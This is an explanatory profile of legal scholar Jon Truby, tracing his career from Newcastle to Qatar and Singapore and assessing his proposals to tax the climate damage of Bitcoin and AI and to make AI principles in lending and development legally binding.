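# Jon Truby: legal scholar of financial technology, climate and artificial intelligence

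## Who is Jon Truby and what posts has he held?

Jon Truby is a British-trained legal scholar who writes on environmental taxation, financial technology and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is a Visiting Research Associate Professor at the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, where he leads work on AI and technology law. He also holds a UNESCO Chair on AI law and sustainability and chairs the International Law Association's committee on AI and technology law. He published most of his work during his thirteen years at Qatar University, including a 2018 paper on Bitcoin's electricity consumption, which led to interviews with Newsweek, The Independent and Nature Middle East. Over the next four years, he published articles on AI and the United Nations' development goals, and on letting firms try out new technology under a regulator's supervision.

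Almost all the public information about Truby's career comes from profiles and announcements by the institutions that employ or appoint him. These are good evidence for dates and titles but weaker evidence for rank and influence.

### Newcastle, the City and environmental tax

The fullest account of Jon Truby's career is his Newcastle University staff profile, *Dr Jon Truby*. He studied law at Newcastle from 2002 to 2005 and graduated with first-class honours. He spent the next year on the Legal Practice Course, the vocational stage of a solicitor's training, at the College of Law in York, specialising in corporate and commercial law. He then practised in the City of London at what the university calls only a "top ten global law firm". The dates leave about two years for this, because by 2008 he was back in Newcastle to start a doctorate, which he finished in 2011.

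Truby's doctorate dealt with environmental tax law and its effect on behaviour, including how people produce and consume energy. An environmental tax puts a price on something harmful, such as a flight or a tonne of carbon dioxide, and leaves people to decide how to do less of it. If one country taxes a polluting industry, however, the industry may move to a country that does not. A charge at the border can offset that, but it may then fall on developing countries that were promised concessions under trade law. Truby wrote about this conflict in a 2010 article, and around the same time wrote on how to turn Britain's Air Passenger Duty into an environmental tax.

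He continued to write on the subject. In 2012 he examined a legal challenge to the European Union's decision to bring airlines into its emissions trading scheme, under which firms need a permit for each tonne they emit. In 2014 he wrote about taxing ships' emissions as an alternative to that scheme. In a 2017 article he discussed Volkswagen's liability for the tax revenue that governments lost because the company had fitted cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

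Truby left England for Qatar University, which he joined in 2010, a year before his doctorate ended. He continued to apply tax law in his research there. In a 2012 chapter, he examined fiscal measures for the new cars that Gulf states import, and in 2019 he and Aaron Harmon, a colleague in Doha, wrote about legal and fiscal tools for making buildings in Qatar greener.

### The Centre for Law and Development

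At Qatar University, Truby was an associate professor in the College of Law and director of its research centre, the Centre for Law and Development. In *Director Message*, Truby described the Centre as a place where industry, academics and government could meet, and put the needs of Qatar first. The Centre worked with ministries on legislation and policy, trained people in law, and took its research topics from the Qatar National Vision and the National Development Strategy, the state's own plans. This focus on the state's needs helps to explain why so many of the papers end in recommendations to a government.

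Much of Truby's research funding came from the Qatar National Research Fund. Newcastle University says he has "secured and delivered" over $6 million in grants, but the sums listed in its profile of him add up to about $7.7 million. That total includes one entry of $2 million or more for sponsorship of the Centre as a whole. Other entries include $700,000 for a study of financial regulation in Qatar and $573,000 for a project on young drivers, which used data from devices that record how a car is driven. Truby and two colleagues later published an article on how the law should balance road safety against privacy in such devices.

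A separate $900,000 teaching grant funded an online "TradeLab", a legal clinic in which students write reports on real questions of trade law. Several Qatari students had already published such reports in 2017. Newcastle University also credits Truby's work in the Gulf with Qatar's first master's and doctoral programmes in law, a continuing education programme for lawyers, and a peer-reviewed law journal in Arabic and English. In 2020, the European Commission awarded €30,000 for courses on EU law, the first award of its kind in the region according to the university's profile of Truby. The profile does not separate his share of this work from that of his colleagues.

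Qatar University's *Published SCOPUS*, a list of its output from 2017 to 2022, shows how the Centre's research changed during these years. The early entries under Truby's name concern emissions, energy markets and the financing of terrorism. Work on Bitcoin and financial technology appears from 2018, and work on artificial intelligence from 2020.

Financial technology, or fintech, means digital tools that deliver or change financial services, such as mobile payments or automated lending. Truby came to it through the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals with 169 targets that UN member states adopted in 2015 for 2030. Their subjects include poverty, health, clean energy and the rule of law, and they cost far more than aid budgets can supply. In September 2018 Truby sat on a panel at the UN in New York on whether cryptocurrencies and blockchains could help pay for them. A 2019 book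 chapter combined the two halves of his work, financial technology and fiscal law, as ways to fund the SDGs.

### Blockchain for trade finance

The largest research grant on the list, $2.5 million from the Qatar National Research Fund in 2018, went to a project on using blockchain to finance international trade. Sellers in such trade have long been reluctant to ship before they have the money, and buyers to pay before the goods are on their way. Banks address this with a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay as soon as the seller hands over documents that match the agreed terms. The most important document is the bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo, because whoever holds it can usually claim the goods. Couriers carry the documents from bank to bank, and clerks compare them line by line. A misspelt name can delay payment for days. A dishonest trader can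 also borrow twice against one cargo, since neither lender sees the other's file.

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers hold in identical copies, so no single party can secretly alter an old entry. If trade documents are kept on a blockchain, the buyer, the seller, the carrier and the banks all see the same version, and a program can release the payment once the carrier confirms the shipment. But the law must allow courts to treat a digital entry as a bill of lading, and it must establish which country's rules govern a record held in many countries at once.

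The Doha centre worked on this legal side. In 2020 Truby, Andrew Dahdal and Hussam Botosh linked blockchain trade finance to Qatar's attempt to diversify its economy. A year later Imad Antoine Ibrahim and Truby published what they call in the title "a roadmap and a manual" for governing the technology in Qatar. Ibrahim also compiled a report from interviews with lawyers and trade-finance specialists, and Qatar University lists it under the grant's number. In 2022 Truby, Dahdal and Oriol Caudevilla Parellada compared how global blockchain platforms for trade finance govern themselves, and the effect on local law in six jurisdictions.

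That last step was necessary because Qatar would gain little from even excellent rules for digital trade documents if courts in the trading partner's country still required paper. The grant's title described an "end-to-end" solution with legal, technological and economic parts. The university's list of results includes articles and interviews, but no statute or working system.

### The co-authors

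Truby alone wrote the 2018 Bitcoin article and the 2020 article on AI and the SDGs. He wrote most of his later work with a small group from Doha, and the proposals are as much theirs as his.

Rafael Dean Brown, now a Clinical Associate Professor at Qatar University's College of Law, is the closest of these collaborators on AI. His own research topics include whether an AI system could be a legal person and own property. He and Truby wrote a 2020 article on "digital thought clones", software models of how a particular person thinks. He also co-wrote the papers on AI in banking, gaps in the EU's data-protection and AI rules, and supervised testing of high-risk AI.

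Dahdal's background is in financial and company law, and he wrote the textbook *Business Law in Qatar* (2022). Besides the work on trade finance, he and Truby wrote about AI in banking, blockchain in Islamic finance, and a shared testing scheme for financial technology across the Gulf states.

Ibrahim works on water and climate law. He, Truby and Brown published a short book in 2022 on what big data means for treaties over shared rivers, and he and Truby wrote on digital technology in farming. He also co-wrote the paper with Brown on testing high-risk AI. By September 2025 he had moved to the University of Twente in the Netherlands, according to the affiliation in his editorial for the Asian Journal of Law and Society, *Aren’t We Sick and Tired of This Broken System Called “International Law”?* (Ibrahim, 2025). Caudevilla Parellada had a narrower part, working on the six-jurisdiction comparison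 of 2022.

In 2022, Brown, Dahdal and Ibrahim co-wrote a second paper with Truby on the climate damage caused by Bitcoin. The four were still publishing together in 2026, three years after Truby left Qatar University.

### Between Doha and Singapore

After 2023, before moving to the second university, Truby ran MENA Executive Training, a company in Doha that prepares people for professional certificates in data privacy. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) issues those certificates, and its *Jon Truby, CIPP/E, CIPM* presents him as the Middle East's first trainer for its certificate in AI governance. He spoke at an online IAPP meeting for the region in March 2024 and at one in Qatar in May 2025, so his business in the Gulf overlapped with his post in Singapore.

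He also became a Visiting Fellow of AI Law and Governance at Newcastle, his old law school. IAPP calls this a visiting professorship, but the university's own title is safer to use. IAPP also describes Truby as a recognised "regulatory policy influencer" of the European Parliament's rules on data privacy and AI, but names no provision that he influenced. Newcastle University reports that Stanford University names him among the "World's Top 2% Scientists". The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues produce that ranking using a formula based on citations. Truby's place in it is a real achievement and means that other authors cite him often, but it does not show that he has changed the law.

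The earliest evidence of Truby's Singapore post is from late 2024. *Researchers' Activities*, from the NUS Centre for International Law (CIL), lists him as a discussant at a lunch meeting on technology and justice that the Singapore Judicial College held at the Supreme Court in November or December. He had therefore joined CIL by the end of that year, perhaps some months before.

### The UNESCO Chair

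A UNESCO Chair is a programme of research and teaching that a university runs under an agreement with UNESCO, and the chairholder is the academic in charge. UNESCO's list of chairs, dated 19 May 2026, names Jon Mark Truby as the holder and says the chair was established in 2026, so it must have started in the first months of that year (UNESCO, 2026). CIL's announcement of the appointment is undated. The list includes three other chairs in Singapore, two of which are also at NUS and cover social policy and architectural heritage.

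According to *UNESCO Chair on Artificial Intelligence Law and Sustainability*, from the NUS Centre for International Law (CIL), the programme is to run for four years and be especially useful to Asia and the Global South. Its main activity so far is a series of events at universities in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), from May 2026 to April 2027. CIL pays for the events, and the host university provides the room and at least two panellists. CIL also offers young legal scholars from ASEAN countries a month in Singapore, with flights, housing, a stipend and the chance to publish with Truby's team.

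The first event took place in Hanoi on 20 May 2026 and drew more than 100 people. Truby's lecture treated the governance of AI in Southeast Asia primarily as a question of sustainable development, and only secondarily as one of technology regulation. On this view, a regulator who asks only whether a system is accurate or secure will overlook who gains from it and how much energy and water it uses. Vietnamese scholars responded with more local concerns, including the use of AI in public offices and safeguards for human rights. This account comes from the NUS Centre for International Law's *UNESCO Chair ASEAN Lecture Series in Vietnam* (2026), which Truby compiled with the Chair's coordinator, Sheikh Sultan Aadil Huque.

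Three weeks later he was in Cambridge for a workshop on "law-following AI". According to NUS Centre for International Law's *Dr Jon Truby participates in Cambridge University Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* (2026), the subject is how to design AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, to obey human law reliably.

### The International Law Association and the OECD

The International Law Association (ILA) is a private society of international lawyers. Its committees study a field for several years and present reports and draft resolutions at a conference held every two years. The resolutions are not binding, but they can influence courts and governments as careful statements of what the law is or should become.

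The association's Executive Council approved a Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Technology Law on 18 May 2025 and appointed Truby as chair, with Brown and the Qatari lawyer Ahmed Essa Al-Sulaiti as co-rapporteurs, the members who draft and present its reports. NUS Centre for International Law's *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2025) sets out a mandate of four years and five areas of study:

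- global norms, governance and the comparison of national rules
- AI and human rights
- accountability and governance across borders
- AI in particular sectors of law
- sustainable and ethical development of AI

The third is perhaps the hardest for existing law to handle. A company in one country may train a system, run it from servers in a second and harm somebody in a third, and it is quite unclear where the injured person should sue.

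The committee is to produce guidelines and "model instruments", texts that a state could adopt as they stand or adapt. Each area has a sub-committee. Members come from well beyond Truby's own circle and include Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie University in Australia, who leads the sub-committee on accountability, and Werner Zdouc, a former director of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body Secretariat. NUS Centre for International Law's *ILA Biennial Conference 2026 Vienna* (2026) announced a ninety-minute open session at the association's Vienna conference on 18 August 2026, fifteen months into the committee's mandate. Each sub-committee had ten minutes to describe its current work and future plans, and the agenda included no finished guideline.

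Truby's third appointment is to an expert group of OECD.AI, the AI policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The group's members come from universities, industry and government. They assess the climate effects of AI computing and develop common measures of computing capacity and its sustainability. Without such measures, a government can hardly tell how much AI computing its territory hosts, let alone regulate the emissions. *CIL Researcher Dr Jon Truby Appointed to OECD.AI Expert Group*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, calls it the group on Compute and Climate, while the OECD.AI profile *Jon Truby, PhD* calls it the Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience. Truby is a participating expert and does not speak for the OECD.

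### AI sovereignty

Since early 2025 Truby has also been guest editor of a special issue of the Asian Journal of Law and Society on AI sovereignty. The call for papers, *AI Sovereignty and International Law* (2025), defines the term as "the capacity of states to control and regulate AI within their borders".

Data localisation, one of the topics in the call, shows why this is difficult. A state may require companies to keep its citizens' data on servers inside the country, where its own regulators and courts can reach the data more easily than foreign governments can. But such a law may breach the state's commitments under trade agreements to let data flow across borders. It may also raise emissions if companies have to build extra data centres where the electricity comes from coal. Control over surveillance raises a different worry, because a government that is sovereign over AI in this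 sense is free to use it against its own people. The call includes the question of what international law can do about that.

In Hanoi a year later, Truby used a fuller definition. He argued that sovereignty over AI is a state's accountable capacity to exercise real control over data, computing power, technical standards, infrastructure and remedies, and he warned against confusing it with digital isolation. A small state that can pass any AI law it likes meets the first definition, but it fails the second if it depends entirely on foreign chips and cloud companies. Because the capacity must be accountable, unchecked surveillance doesn't count as a success. It is unclear how much control the fuller definition requires, given that hardly any country makes its own advanced chips.

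In *Diplomacy in the age of AI*, Truby, Dahdal and colleagues (2026) distinguish sovereignty from what they call AI diplomacy. They compare the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union, and treat infrastructure, tools and regulations as bargaining chips. They argue that cooperating on governance and helping other countries build skills can make AI a source of stability between states.

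Authors had until 15 October 2025 to submit full manuscripts for the special issue. On 12 December, some of them presented draft articles at a CIL workshop that the International Law Association's *Governing AI for People, Planet and Progress* (2025) advertised as a preliminary to India's AI summit. The journal planned to publish the issue in 2026, but by early December that year there was no sign that it had appeared. A different special issue, on AI and warfare, did come out in 2026, in the Asia Pacific Journal of International Humanitarian Law. Truby led CIL's part in it with two colleagues, Samuel White and Danielle Yeow, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *New Special Issue Published* (2026).

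## How does he propose to cut the climate damage of Bitcoin and AI?

Truby usually proposes putting a price on pollution. He first proposed this for planes, ships and cars, and in 2018 for Bitcoin. In his recent work on AI, he gives more weight to disclosure and to states' duties under international law.

### A price on pollution

A shipowner pays for fuel but not for the climate damage its exhaust does to others. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. A tax on emissions charges the owner for that harm, so the owner will cut emissions wherever that is cheaper than paying the tax. Burning a tonne of heavy fuel oil releases roughly 3.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide would add about $155 to the price of each tonne of fuel. Some owners might sail more slowly or fit a better propeller, and others would simply pay.

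Truby considered such a tax as the alternative to EU emissions trading in his 2014 article *Maritime Emissions Taxation*. At the time, no binding international agreement required shipping to cut its emissions as other industries had to. In a trading scheme, the government fixes total emissions and the market sets the permit price, while a tax fixes the price but leaves total emissions uncertain. Under either system, ships can often escape regional rules by refuelling or unloading elsewhere, just as Bitcoin miners can by moving their machines.

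### Why Bitcoin uses so much electricity

Bitcoin has no bank to keep its accounts, so the computers that share its ledger must agree on which payments to add next. Under proof of work, they compete for the right to choose.

A miner, meaning anyone who runs a competing machine, gathers recent payments into a block and adds an arbitrary number. The machine puts the block through a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a random-looking number. If the result falls below a set target, the block joins the ledger and the miner collects new bitcoins plus fees. Otherwise, the machine changes the arbitrary number and tries again, because nobody knows a faster method than guessing.

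Bitcoin mining deliberately requires a lot of computation to deter fraud. To erase an old payment, a fraudster would have to repeat the work for the block containing it and for every block since, and work faster than all the honest miners combined.

However, extra machines do not produce bitcoins any faster, because about every two weeks the software adjusts the target so that a block still takes ten minutes on average. A miner who buys more machines wins a bigger share of the same reward, so the others buy more too, and they all use more electricity to process the same payments.

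Miners' income limits how much electricity they can use. Suppose a day's rewards are worth $30 million and electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour. Miners as a group cannot spend more than $30 million a day for long, and that sum buys 600 million kilowatt-hours. If bitcoin's price doubles, so does the limit. The American environmental group NRDC also links price to electricity use in a letter to the US government's science policy office. More efficient machines do not lower the limit, because miners can run more of them for the same money.

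An alternative called proof of stake removes the race. The network picks one participant to check each block. A participant's chance of being picked depends on how many coins they have put up as a deposit, so running more machines gives no advantage.

### The 2018 proposals

When Truby took up the subject, the analysis site Digiconomist estimated that Bitcoin used 73 terawatt-hours of energy a year, twice as much as Qatar. In *Clamping down on Bitcoin's thirst for energy* (Sarant, 2018), Truby said that 60% of mining took place in China, where miners still relied overwhelmingly on coal, gas and oil.

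In *Decarbonizing Bitcoin* (2018), Truby looked for a way to reduce Bitcoin's climate damage without harming a technology he considers valuable. No company runs Bitcoin, so governments have no operator to charge for the damage. His measures instead apply to people connected with Bitcoin whom governments can regulate.

| Measure | Who pays | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fee, collected by brokers | Buyers of digital coins | Buyers choose coins with lower emissions |
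| "Sin tax" surcharge on ownership | Holders of digital coins | Polluting coins become less attractive to keep |
| Charge on smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically | Users of those contracts | Users move to cleaner blockchains |
| Green taxes or restrictions on mining machines | Miners who buy or import them | Manufacturers build machines that use less power |

He also discussed limiting the emissions of a transaction and setting a proper carbon price. Of all these options, he favoured fiscal measures. According to Sarant, the charge would be high for coins mined with dirty fuels and close to zero for clean ones. Buyers would shift to cleaner coins first, miners and hardware makers would follow their customers, and eventually developers would have a reason to abandon proof of work.

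The tax on machines is the weakest of the four if its purpose is efficiency, because more efficient machines don't lower the ceiling. It could still help, more crudely, by leaving miners less money to spend on electricity. The charges on buyers and holders are better targeted because they make the coin less desirable, which lowers the price that funds the mining.

### From electricity to deaths

Four years later, in *Blockchain, climate damage, and death*, Truby, Brown and colleagues (2022) expressed the damage in human lives. They also extended the argument to non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique digital certificates of ownership that people were then buying for digital art. NFT sales reached $10.7 billion in the third quarter of 2021. Most NFTs ran on Ethereum, a blockchain that still used proof of work.

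The calculation has three steps, and Digiconomist supplied the first two. It estimates how much miners spend on electricity and what price they pay, which shows how many kilowatt-hours they use, and then multiplies that by the average emissions per kilowatt-hour. For Bitcoin in October 2021, the result was 83.44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. To convert emissions into deaths, Truby and his colleagues used the economist Daniel Bressler's estimate that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020, about the lifetime emissions of three and a half Americans, would cause one additional death somewhere in the world by 2100.

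83,440,000 tonnes ÷ 4,434 tonnes per death ≈ 18,818 deaths

One year of emissions causes these deaths over the rest of the century. The same division gives 8,326 deaths for a year of Ethereum. For NFTs, Truby and colleagues multiplied 942,812 sales in one month by 85.47 kilograms of emissions per sale, which gives about 80,600 tonnes, or 18 deaths.

The arithmetic is right, but 18,818 deaths is a more exact figure than the assumptions behind it justify. Nobody meters Bitcoin's electricity use, and Alex de Vries, who founded Digiconomist, told Gizmodo that one can estimate the network's total computing power but cannot see who is taking part or with what devices. The fuel used to generate the electricity matters just as much. In April 2025 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated Bitcoin's electricity use at about 138 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice the 2018 figure, but put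 its emissions at only 39.8 million tonnes. Dividing that by 4,434 gives roughly 9,000 deaths, less than half the number in the 2022 paper.

Bressler's rate is also uncertain. His central figure assumes that emissions stay high and the world warms by about 4°C by 2100. If governments cut emissions faster than that, each tonne does less harm. The rate counts only deaths from heat and cold, and including deaths from floods and crop failures would raise it. It is reasonable to say that a year of Bitcoin's emissions may cause thousands of deaths, perhaps more than ten thousand, though the paper gives no range.

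The 85.47-kilogram figure for NFTs is harder to defend because it is an average, the network's emissions divided by its transactions. Truby and colleagues assume that the number of machines depends on the demand for transactions, and they conclude that every NFT sale contributes to somebody's death. But one sale more or less would have left nearly all the machines running, since miners earned newly created coins whether a block was full or half empty. A boom in NFTs could raise emissions by raising fees and the price of Ether, Ethereum's currency, but a per-sale average does not measure that effect. Truby and colleagues do call the result hypothetical, and they concede that treating all NFT sales as if they took place on Ethereum may be inaccurate.

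### Miners who move

De Vries raised the main practical objection in 2018, when he warned Sarant of a "waterbed effect", in which pressure on miners in one country makes them reappear in another.

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and about half the world's miners went offline at once. By October the network's computing power was recovering, and the United States hosted over 30% of it. The Tony Blair Institute found that the ban may have raised emissions, because miners who had used cheap Chinese hydropower moved to places such as Kazakhstan, where fossil fuels are cheap. Truby and colleagues call the ban "blunt but effective" inside China but accept that it failed globally. They suggest that China could have banned exports of the most polluting machines, and that the countries receiving them could have taxed or regulated them.

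Missoula County in Montana had also required new miners to pay for new renewable power, and New York's regulator had let municipal utilities charge miners more for electricity. Such rules can protect a town's grid and keep its residents' bills down, but they do little for the climate if miners can move to a town without them.

The 2022 paper recommends many measures of this kind, including an end to electricity subsidies for miners, efficiency standards, compulsory clean energy or carbon offsets, and an annual fee for each machine, modelled on Britain's vehicle tax. It also recommends that governments phase out proof of work, as they have phased out inefficient appliances. Its best reply to de Vries is to impose a charge at exchanges, where people swap ordinary money for digital coins, instead of on miners. An exchange needs banks and a licence, so it cannot quickly move to Kazakhstan. The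 charge would depend on the estimated emissions of each blockchain.

In the earlier example, a charge that cut bitcoin's price by a fifth would reduce the day's rewards from $30 million to $24 million, and the ceiling on electricity use from 600 million to 480 million kilowatt-hours, wherever the machines were. A tax on electricity has a stronger effect where it applies. Hebous and Vernon (2023), economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimate that a tax of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cover the climate damage of mining, and 8.7 cents would cover air pollution too. At 4.5 cents, the ceiling in the example would drop to about 316 million kilowatt-hours, but only if every country with cheap power adopted the tax.

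Schneier on Security's *Decarbonizing Cryptocurrencies through Taxation* supports Truby's side of this argument. It argues that even if only a few countries tax proof-of-work coins, demand falls everywhere, and speculators who expect lower prices may sell, pushing them lower still. Some buyers would avoid the tax by buying a clean coin on a regulated exchange and swapping it for bitcoin on an unregulated one. Most people probably wouldn't bother for a small charge, but a small charge might not achieve much either. *Taxing Bitcoin* (2022), an economic model fitted to prices from 2014 to 2019, estimates that fully displacing miners' electricity costs would have taken an average initial tax of 35% of the coin's price. The largest possible reduction in those costs would have taken 347.5%. Truby and his co-authors do not propose a rate, so it is hard to say how much their charge would save.

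### After Ethereum's switch

Truby and his colleagues wrote in 2022 that the future of the industry depended on whether Ethereum could move to proof of stake safely. Ethereum made the move that September, and its electricity use fell by more than 99%. This was strong evidence for Truby's claim, which he had made since 2018, that a large blockchain doesn't need proof of work.

Ethereum's switch is weaker evidence for his account of how change happens. The 2022 paper gives part of the credit to artists and collectors who were ashamed of their emissions. Yet Sarant reported that Ethereum's developers were already debating the switch in 2018, well before the NFT boom. Social pressure may have sped up their decision, but no government had to impose a tax to bring it about. Truby and his co-authors also hoped that Ethereum's success would persuade other blockchains to follow, but Bitcoin, by far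 the largest polluter, has not switched.

Governments have mostly stopped short of what Truby wanted. New York's senate passed a bill to halt new proof-of-work mining until the state had assessed its environmental impact, but the version that became law in November 2022 imposed only a two-year pause on permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply miners. In March 2022, a European Parliament committee voted down a text that could have kept proof-of-work coins off the EU market. Instead, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied in full since 30 December 2024, requires issuers and exchanges to publish information about the climate impact of the method each coin uses to verify transactions.

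Disclosure on a website does not by itself raise the price a buyer pays, and it is unlikely to deter someone who wants bitcoin because its price is rising. But it removes one obstacle to Truby's plan. A tax authority that wants to charge more for coins with high emissions needs an emissions estimate for each coin, and European exchanges now have to provide the data for those estimates. In 2018 Truby hoped to use data collected to combat money laundering for a similar purpose, to show the authorities who owned which coins. By 2022 no government had used the data this way.

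American policy has moved in the opposite direction. Howson (2025) writes in *While Bitcoin Fuels World Leaders' Ambitions* that President Trump has set up a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve and a task force to bring digital assets into the mainstream. A government that holds bitcoins has a financial interest in a high price, which pays for more mining.

### From mining to AI

Some cryptocurrency mining hardware had moved to AI before lawyers turned their attention to AI. CoreWeave, now a large supplier of AI computing, began as a company that mined Ether. Cheap power and similar buildings suit both businesses.

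In the slides for his lecture *International Law Responses to Planetary Threats*, Truby (2025) describes AI as both "a problem and as a solution" for sustainability. He lists its benefits as better climate models, precision farming, new materials and power grids that can handle more wind and solar power, and its problems as energy use, water scarcity, exhausted resources and electronic waste. He discussed these problems again in a 2026 interview about his UNESCO Chair, summarised in the Centre for International Law's *Jon Truby featured by UNESCO in a new conversation on AI law*.

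A data centre's servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many centres evaporate water to carry it away. Heat and current slowly wear out the chips, but operators often replace them before then because newer ones do more work for the same power. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity demand would double by 2030, with AI as the main cause. Wicker (2025) reports in *Climate crisis* that renewables would meet only half of it, and that data centres can compete with local people for water.

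*Artificial intelligence the earth system and the law*, a 2025 article, criticises the emerging AI rules in the EU and Britain as "overly human-centric" because they address harm to a system's users but give too little attention to the mines and power stations that supply it.

Truby bases part of his approach on international law. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in 2024, and the International Court of Justice in 2025, advised that states must take serious care to prevent climate harm, including harm by private companies under their control. These opinions carry weight, though they are not binding. According to the Centre for International Law's *AI, Satellite Technologies and Climate Sustainability*, Truby has worked out what they imply for "high-demand digital infrastructure" and for what governments buy. On this reasoning, a state that approves a huge data centre without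 asking where the power will come from may be breaching a legal duty. He also wants to use satellite data to monitor emissions, which would give regulators evidence independent of the company.

The parallel between AI and Bitcoin is good as far as the damage goes. In both cases, a private business keeps the profit while others bear part of the damage, and outsiders can't easily find out how large that damage is. A country with strict rules may also lose investment to one with lax rules. More efficient machines save less energy than expected in both cases. Bitcoin's software makes mining harder when machines improve. AI has no such rule, but cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. Tech Policy Press cites this rebound in arguing for compulsory disclosure of energy use and electronic waste.

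The parallel between Bitcoin and AI fails because they use electricity for different things. Since dropping proof of work, Ethereum has done the same job with a tiny fraction of the power, so nearly all of its old consumption was avoidable. AI has no equivalent switch, because its computing produces the answers that users ask for, and some of those answers may cut emissions elsewhere. A regulator can sensibly aim to eliminate proof of work, but with AI it has to decide how much computing is worth the emissions, and for which purposes.

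AI is in one respect easier to regulate than Bitcoin mining, because its largest operators are known companies with enormous buildings and electricity contracts, and they could not hide their electricity use as anonymous miners can. In *AI laws overlook environmental damage*, Du Toit proposes energy labels for AI systems, like those on refrigerators, and tax incentives for cleaner choices. Truby's 2025 slides mention treaties, soft law and international bodies, but no tax. His older idea of a carbon price paid by power stations may work better, because it would affect both miners and AI companies without requiring officials to decide whose computing was useful.

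## What rules does he want for AI in finance and development?

Truby's first articles on AI, all from 2020, deal with decisions software makes about people, such as who gets a loan. He wanted governments to turn voluntary principles into law and continually check that developers obeyed them. He made the case most fully in *Governing Artificial Intelligence to benefit the UN Sustainable Development Goals*.

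### The argument for regulating early

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large technology companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust.
2. They will therefore not keep to voluntary standards for AI.
3. Unregulated AI will sooner or later do some grave harm.
4. Legislators will then react in haste, with rules so strict that they block useful AI.
5. So governments should regulate first, with lighter and better-designed rules.

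Truby supports the first step well. He cites fines for breaking competition and data-protection law, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook gave a data-mining company access to the personal information of over 87 million users. The second step is weaker. Most of his examples are breaches of binding law, which is a good reason to inspect these companies but also suggests that another statute won't be enough to make them comply. The examples are also weak evidence about banks, which make many of the lending decisions he worries about and already have regulators.

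The third step is mostly assertion. There is evidence that AI has already done harm. Software used in American courts, for example, rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend. But Truby says such harm has gone "relatively unnoticed", which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that a grave harm will inevitably cause outrage.

*Banking on AI* (Truby, Brown and Dahdal, 2020), a companion article, gives a precedent for the fourth step. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators imposed many new rules and banks' compliance costs rose. This shows that legislators react strongly to a disaster, but not that they went too far, since a rule can be expensive for banks and still be worth having.

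The conclusion also depends on early rules being better than late ones, although early legislators know less about the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, without waiting for a disaster, and the Parliament and Council then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still over-regulates, especially for high-risk AI, and that this year's amendments were "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, regulating early does not necessarily prevent over-regulation.

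### Three threats to the development goals

Truby takes his figures on AI's wider effects from Vinuesa and colleagues, who found that AI could help to achieve 128 of the 169 SDG targets and hinder 58. At least 17 targets must therefore be on both lists. The figures don't measure the size of each effect.

His first case is money laundering, which falls under SDG 16 on peace, justice and strong institutions. Banks and investigators use AI to detect suspicious transfers, but criminals can use the same software to learn which patterns escape detection. Truby thinks developing countries are most at risk, because data security may be poor and gangs can bribe or threaten the officials who use the software. He proposes strict limits on staff access, real-time reports of any breach, and a failsafe that takes the software offline if someone tries to copy it.

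He also argues that a stolen copy of anti-laundering software would be hard to improve if the authorities kept their data safe, because it would have nothing new to learn from. That is plausible, but a gang could still use an ageing copy to test its transfers in advance. Truby cites an experiment in which software learned to manipulate a market, but no actual case of such theft, so this threat is possible rather than demonstrated.

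The second case is access to credit. One target of SDG 8 is access to banking, insurance and financial services for all, and about 1.7 billion adults had no bank account when Truby wrote. A lender that uses AI and mobile phones can reach people who live hours from a branch, and it can avoid the prejudices of a loan officer. But software trained on past decisions may repeat any unfairness in them on a far larger scale.

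The third case, under SDG 10 on inequality, is the flow of profits out of poor countries. Uber creates work for drivers but takes business from local taxi firms, and its profits go mostly to owners elsewhere. Critics similarly complain that Jumia, the online retailer known as the "Amazon of Africa", is no longer African-owned. Truby concedes that the global economy generally works this way. His remedies fit this case badly, because a transparent, unbiased and fully audited taxi app could still send the same money abroad. A tax on local sales would address the problem more directly, but Truby, surprisingly for a tax lawyer, doesn't propose one here.

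### Five rules and one loan

Truby bases his proposals on the OECD AI Principles of May 2019. The five principles cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They are not binding, and he wants national legislatures to make them binding on developers.

Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, and lends to anyone who scores above 600. The score depends on income and debts, but also on age and first language. Of the 1,000 applicants who speak the majority language, 600 (60%) get a loan, but only 80 (40%) of the 200 who speak a minority language do.

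Under binding principles, a bank would have to explain each refusal of credit, and the applicant's language would not be an acceptable reason. Truby cites a ruling by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which found it discriminatory to base credit decisions on factors such as gender, age and language instead of the applicant's own income and finances. He concludes that a human would have to consider each application, unless developers could build individual profiles. The ruling, as he describes it, does not necessarily require human review, because the tribunal objected to the factors used, and software can assess one person's income as well as a clerk can.

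The developer could delete age and language from the program, but if most speakers of the minority language live in the same districts, an applicant's address will give much the same information. This is why Truby also wants algorithmic auditing, which means checking a system's inputs, outputs and records for bias, harm or breach of a rule. An auditor can compare the 60% with the 40% without knowing how the program works.

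The audits have to be continual because the software keeps learning. In the example, it learns only from people who received loans, since nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If it underrates speakers of the minority language, it may never get the data that would correct the error.

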